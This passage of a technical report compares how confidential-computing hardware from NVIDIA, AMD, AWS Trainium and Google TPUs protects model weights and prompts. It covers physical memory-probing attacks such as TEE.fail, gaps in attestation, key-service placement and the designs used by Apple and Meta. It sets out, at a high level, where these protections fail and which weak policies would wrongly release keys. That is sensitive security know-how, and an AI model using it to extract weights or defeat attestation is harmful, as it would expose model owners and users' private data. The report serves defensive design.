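- NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell GPUs need a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel host. Nertney and Mandakolathur list as a goal that probes on PCIe and DDR memory should not leak data, but leave the protection of host memory to the processor makers, who do not promise it.
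- AMD's MI455X depends on an EPYC 9006 host. AMD lists mitigations for physical attacks among that series' new features, but nobody outside AMD appears to have tested them against a memory probe.
- Google's TPU 8tx will use a fifth-generation EPYC, the generation on which TEE.fail worked. Google needs to explain how the 8tx would resist this attack, especially in customers' own data centres.

Trainium's protection does not depend on SEV-SNP or TDX, but its customers rely on AWS to keep probes out of the building.

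The processor makers do not regard the attacks as failures of their products. AMD plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise cites the company's long-standing exclusion of physical attacks, and confirms that the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6. An update could not fix the cause. Intel told the researchers that new microcode, the low-level instructions it can replace after sale, cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

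Asad and colleagues think it is reasonable to exclude physical attacks. They say the customer trusts the cloud company to look after the hardware but not to run the hypervisor. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to protect against.

Schneier has the stronger argument about marketing, because a customer who hears that "the operator cannot see your data" will not assume an exception for an operator who physically tampers with the hardware. In practice, the danger depends on who owns the server. At a large cloud company, a rogue employee would need to get into the data centre, find the right machine and control its operating system. The owner of a few servers in a rented room can do all of that alone. Chuang and colleagues were most concerned about blockchain services that let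 anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. After they disclosed the attack, some of those services began to accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. The model company could do the same, but it would then have to trust whoever vouches for the location.

Owners of the most valuable models must meet a stricter standard. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defined five security levels for model weights in 2024. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the top two are meant to withstand theft by state-backed groups and require a TEE that resists physical attacks. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, RAND judged that current GPUs fall short, citing NVIDIA's own H100 documents. None of the six designs in the table clearly meets the requirement.

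Keeping unencrypted weights out of the host's memory can reduce the exposure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the host passes along encrypted weights and only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. The host would then need no TEE for this purpose, and someone probing its memory would find nothing useful. The Graphcore and Huawei prototypes work roughly like this. NVIDIA's GPUs do not, since the guest decrypts the weights before encrypting them again for the GPU.

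### Unencrypted memory inside the accelerator's package

An attacker who opens the server can probe the host's memory because its modules sit in accessible sockets. Makers often leave an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory unencrypted because, as with the H100, probing it inside the package would probably destroy the chip. They also do so for speed. A GPU constantly reads its weights from this memory, and *CloakLM* (2026) argues that encryption would slow every access too much. The encryption would have to keep up with about 8 terabytes per second on a Blackwell GPU and 22 on a Rubin, according to VentureBeat. *CloakLM* also describes this memory as unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, which conflicts with what *Confidential LLM Inference* reports about the B100. elsiejang1 found no public evidence of on-chip memory encryption in Google's Ironwood TPU or in Trainium. Leaving this memory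 unencrypted is a sensible compromise for most customers, because an attacker who can open the server has a much easier target in the memory sockets next to the processor.

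## What does it take to serve one model confidentially on several vendors' chips?

Some large AI developers already run their models on several makers' chips. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and NVIDIA's GPUs. By November 2026 it was also running its latest models on AMD's Helios racks. OpenAI and Meta use NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs. AMD (2026) named all three developers as collaborators when it launched Helios in July. Vahdat says Google's TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including frontier labs.

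A developer can use a chip without turning on its confidential features, so these deployments don't show that anyone serves a model confidentially on all four. Suppose the model company wants to do that with its 140 GB model. The weights are the same on every chip, but each kind of chip gives the company's key service different evidence.

### The parts of the service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide a confidential inference system into three parts. Model provisioning encrypts the finished weights so the company can keep them in ordinary cloud storage. The inference service is a program in a TEE that obtains the key, decrypts the weights and answers prompts. The build environment produces that program and the measurements that identify it.

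The program should be a generic loader with no built-in secrets, because anyone who obtains a copy can reverse-engineer it. The same loader can work with many models, so the company rarely has to change it.

The loader obtains the key through the same kind of exchange that a Trn2 instance uses with NitroTPM.

An accelerator can join the system in two ways. With "native support", it has its own TEE, accepts encrypted data and proves its own state. NVIDIA's GPUs work this way, and the MI455X should too. With "bridging", the accelerator has no TEE, and the server ensures that only the protected guest can reach it. Trainium seems to work this way, since AWS treats the whole instance as protected and connects the chip to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight", because data travels from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. Their design doesn't cover the links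 between accelerators, so a company whose model needs several chips has to add its own requirements for those links.

### What reaches the key service

| Platform | Evidence | Who signs it | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU with a TDX or SEV-SNP guest | A report on the guest and one on each GPU | Intel or AMD for the guest, NVIDIA for the GPU | The guest's starting software, and the firmware of the processor and GPU | Proof, independent of the guest, that the guest and GPU belong together |
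| MI455X with an SEV-SNP guest | A report on the guest and, if AMD follows its SEV-TIO specification, one on the GPU | AMD for both | The guest's starting software, processor firmware, and hashes of the GPU's certificate and measurements | Public certificates and reference values for the GPU, and proof that links between GPUs are encrypted |
| Trainium2 (Trn2) | A NitroTPM document | AWS | The instance's starting software and options | The chip's identity and firmware, the hypervisor, and the links between chips |
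| TPUs available to rent | None from a confidential virtual machine | Nobody | Nothing | Google does not let customers attach these TPUs to one |
| TPU 8tx (coming soon) | Not yet published | Not yet published | Each TPU's identity and security settings, according to AMD | A way for customers to check it |

With NVIDIA, the key service relies on the guest to confirm that the GPU in the second report is its own, a weakness that TEE.fail exploited. AMD's specification ties the two reports together more closely by including an identifier from the guest's report in the device's report. The company can't use this link on an MI455X until it has AMD's certificates and reference values for the GPU.

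Attestation reports can have different signers even within one cloud. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a virtual security device that Google manages, which reports on the boot loader and kernel, and AMD's security processor, which reports on hardware and firmware. AMD introduced guest attestation with SEV-SNP, so a guest with only the original SEV probably depends on Google's signature. This may include guests on Google's G4 machines.

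Some customers care about the difference. Vertebrae, whose product processes sensitive work discussions, told Google Cloud that it needs hardware-signed evidence for both the CPU and the GPU.

### Where a single policy breaks down

The company would like its key service to apply one policy everywhere:

- Someone other than the operator has signed evidence that the approved loader is running.
- The accelerator is genuine and has current firmware.
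- The accelerator is connected to this guest.
- The host cannot read the accelerator's memory or the traffic between accelerators.

A server with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs can meet this policy if the company accepts the guest's verification of its GPUs. A server with eight H100s fails because its NVLink traffic is unencrypted. Trn2 fails because AWS is both operator and signer, and because the key service receives no evidence from the Trainium chip. The MI455X may have most of the required protections, but the key service can't confirm them. An ordinary TPU provides no evidence for the key service to check.

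If the company relaxes the policy to accept any machine on which a recognised signer confirms the approved loader, Trn2 now passes, but an SEV-SNP guest with an unprotected MI300X could pass too.

The company can close this gap by writing a loader that requests the key only after verifying the accelerator. The guest's report would then cover the accelerator indirectly, by showing that this loader is running. The method fails on Trainium, where the loader has nothing to verify.

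Even a rule as simple as "reject revoked certificates" would work for NVIDIA's GPUs but not for Trn2.

The company will therefore need a separate policy for each platform. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the weakest policy determines how safe they are. The company might restrict its most valuable model to NVIDIA GPUs and use Trainium for models whose theft would harm it less, or decide that AWS's contract and reviews are good enough.

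Each prompt, however, is exposed only on the machine that processes it, so the company could send a hospital's requests to the platform with the best evidence and other requests to whichever chip is free.

### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The most convenient is the cloud's own service, in the company's account. But anyone who controls the administrator account can loosen the policy, as with AWS's service, and a company that uses several clouds has several such accounts to protect.

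The company can instead run a key service on its own machine. This is the natural choice for the example because one service could handle every cloud. The company would have to protect the keys, secure the connection over the internet and write correct checks for attestation documents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider these checks difficult to engineer, with potential security pitfalls, and the company would have to write them separately for each platform.

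The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is harder with several kinds of chip, because either one TEE has to verify the others before sharing the key, or each platform needs its own key and encrypted copy of the weights. Some TEEs also have no permanent storage, so the key service would have to run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory.

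Separate keys would let the company cut off one platform after a new attack without disturbing the rest. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. They also recommend logging every use of the key.

### One loader, several builds

Each accelerator needs its own drivers, so the company has to build a different image for each platform. A fix to the shared code changes every image's measurements. If the company updates its loader twice a month on four platforms, it will produce nearly 100 sets of reference measurements a year.

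Someone also has to confirm that each image matches the source code. If an attacker breaks into the build environment and inserts code that leaks the weights, the measurements will describe the altered image, and it will pass attestation.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a build process that always produces identical output from the same source, so that the model company, the cloud provider and the customers can each build the image and compare results. If that isn't possible, they can use software to compare the finished program with its source, or adopt a program that a third party has built and checked. Closed-source parts of a vendor's drivers are a problem for all of these methods, because outsiders have no source code to compare.

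### A common format for evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has defined the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) as a common container for evidence. An EAT holds labelled statements that software from different makers can read. Each type of device still needs an agreed set of labels.

*An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes labels for devices that join a confidential virtual machine. Its Device Assignment Token contains a number from the verifier, which shows that the evidence is fresh, and an entry for each device. The entry for a device that supports SPDM holds its certificates, up to 239 measurements, or both. It can also include the TDISP interface report. The virtual machine can send the token by itself or inside a larger one that describes the whole platform.

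*Toward a Standard Device Attestation Token for Device Assignment* (Poirier and Fossati, 2025) describes how a program in a Linux guest would read the devices' evidence from the kernel, package it and send it to an outside verifier. If an NVIDIA GPU and an MI455X both supplied evidence in this form, the key service could use the same software to read it.

A verifier would still need a separate policy for each vendor's chips. The draft adds no security requirements beyond SPDM's and leaves any further ones to whoever uses the token. It also makes the device's signature optional. That accommodates AMD's design, in which the security processor collects unsigned measurements, but a verifier must then find a signature elsewhere.

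The draft also allows entries for older PCIe devices that can't attest, so that customers can keep using them while they introduce newer ones. Such an entry needs only the numbers that identify the device's maker and model, not a signature from the device. A badly written policy that only checked whether each accelerator had an entry could therefore accept an MI300X.

The format would not help with Trainium unless AWS supplied evidence from the chip. Devices built into the processor are outside its scope for now, and CXL is left for later. The June 2026 draft expires on 25 December unless it is renewed.

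### Independent verifiers

The company can also pay an independent verifier to examine the reports and sign a short result, so the key service has to process only that result. In July 2026, *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) reported that Intel Trust Authority had become generally available as a verifier for Google's Confidential Space.

The company must then trust the verifier, because a wrong approval would release the key. Intel's service is independent of Google, but Intel makes the processors it checks. A verifier also cannot compensate for evidence that a chip does not produce.

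An April essay on the blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) supports confidential computing but says its attestation infrastructure "does not work at scale". That complaint is understandable given the model company's four policies and growing list of measurements, but Apple has shown that a large company can make attestation work for a service it controls.

### Caliptra, a shared root of trust

Common formats make evidence easier to read, but a verifier also needs to trust the circuit that produced it. Chip makers have traditionally built roots of trust with inconsistent security properties, according to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*. Caliptra is an attempt to replace these roots of trust with one shared design, and Google already uses it to check its machines.

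The circuit design and firmware are public. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Amazon and Intel are not among the founders.

If every accelerator contained Caliptra, outside experts could examine the code that measures each chip's firmware. Each maker would still write the rest of its firmware and decide which measurements were correct. Caliptra also doesn't encrypt memory or links, so a chip with Caliptra could still expose the weights to the host.

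It is hard to say which accelerators on sale contain the circuit. ABI Research reports that cloud providers increasingly build it into their hardware. But a company's role in the project does not prove that a particular GPU has it, so a customer needs to ask about each product.

At an October 2026 conference, engineers from Google and AMD were due to present a method for giving devices identities over SPDM (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). The maker's certificate shows only that a chip is genuine. If an operator could add its own identity to the chip, a verifier might also be able to confirm whose data centre it belongs to.

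### What Apple and Meta chose

Apple built Private Cloud Compute on its own chips in 2024. When it extended the service to Google Cloud in 2026, it chose Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

In addition to those protections, Apple treats all the software on the server, including the host's operating system, as part of the trusted system, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Ordinary confidential computing lets the operator run any host software, which leaves room for side-channel attacks such as TDXRay. Apple and Google instead developed an open-source host system that outsiders can inspect (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*).

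Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, and it can add entries but not quietly remove them. For any component whose compromise could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent makers' roots of trust, so a stolen Intel signing key, like the one TEE.fail extracted, would presumably not be enough alone to impersonate a server.

The model company could adopt the same rule. A server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU has two independent signers, although they vouch for different parts of it. On Trn2, AWS signs everything. The MI455X's host processor is also made by AMD, so AMD signs the evidence for both. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has the same drawback. A cloud company would have to add another root of trust, as Google does with Titan.

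Apple controls the software on Google's servers, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple promised to publish every binary, provide research tools and give researchers access to live servers through its bug bounty programme. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

Flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that without reproducible builds, nobody outside Apple can confirm that a server runs the published source code. This is a fair criticism of any promise that rests on source code, but researchers can examine the published binaries, and a server's measurements can show whether it is running one of them. Examining binaries takes more skill than reading source code, and a well-hidden flaw could escape notice.

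Meta also relies on hardware TEEs. In April 2025, it announced Private Processing, a service for WhatsApp AI features such as summaries of unread messages. The service is designed to keep the messages hidden from Meta and uses confidential virtual machines and GPUs in confidential mode. At the time, NVIDIA made the only widely available GPUs with such a mode.

### A checkable service without NVIDIA

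Apple's original Private Cloud Compute, which still runs on Apple's own chips, is the clearest example of a production service that uses no NVIDIA hardware and that outsiders can check. Apple publishes each production build in a public log. One outside researcher earned $150,000 for a vulnerability in the service, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). But the model company can't use the service for its own model, because Apple runs it only for Apple's features.

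Google's Private AI Compute runs on TPUs, but outsiders could not check its servers' attestation when NCC Group reviewed the system. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a persistent memory for user data that works across devices, so users now have more to lose if Google approves a server it shouldn't.
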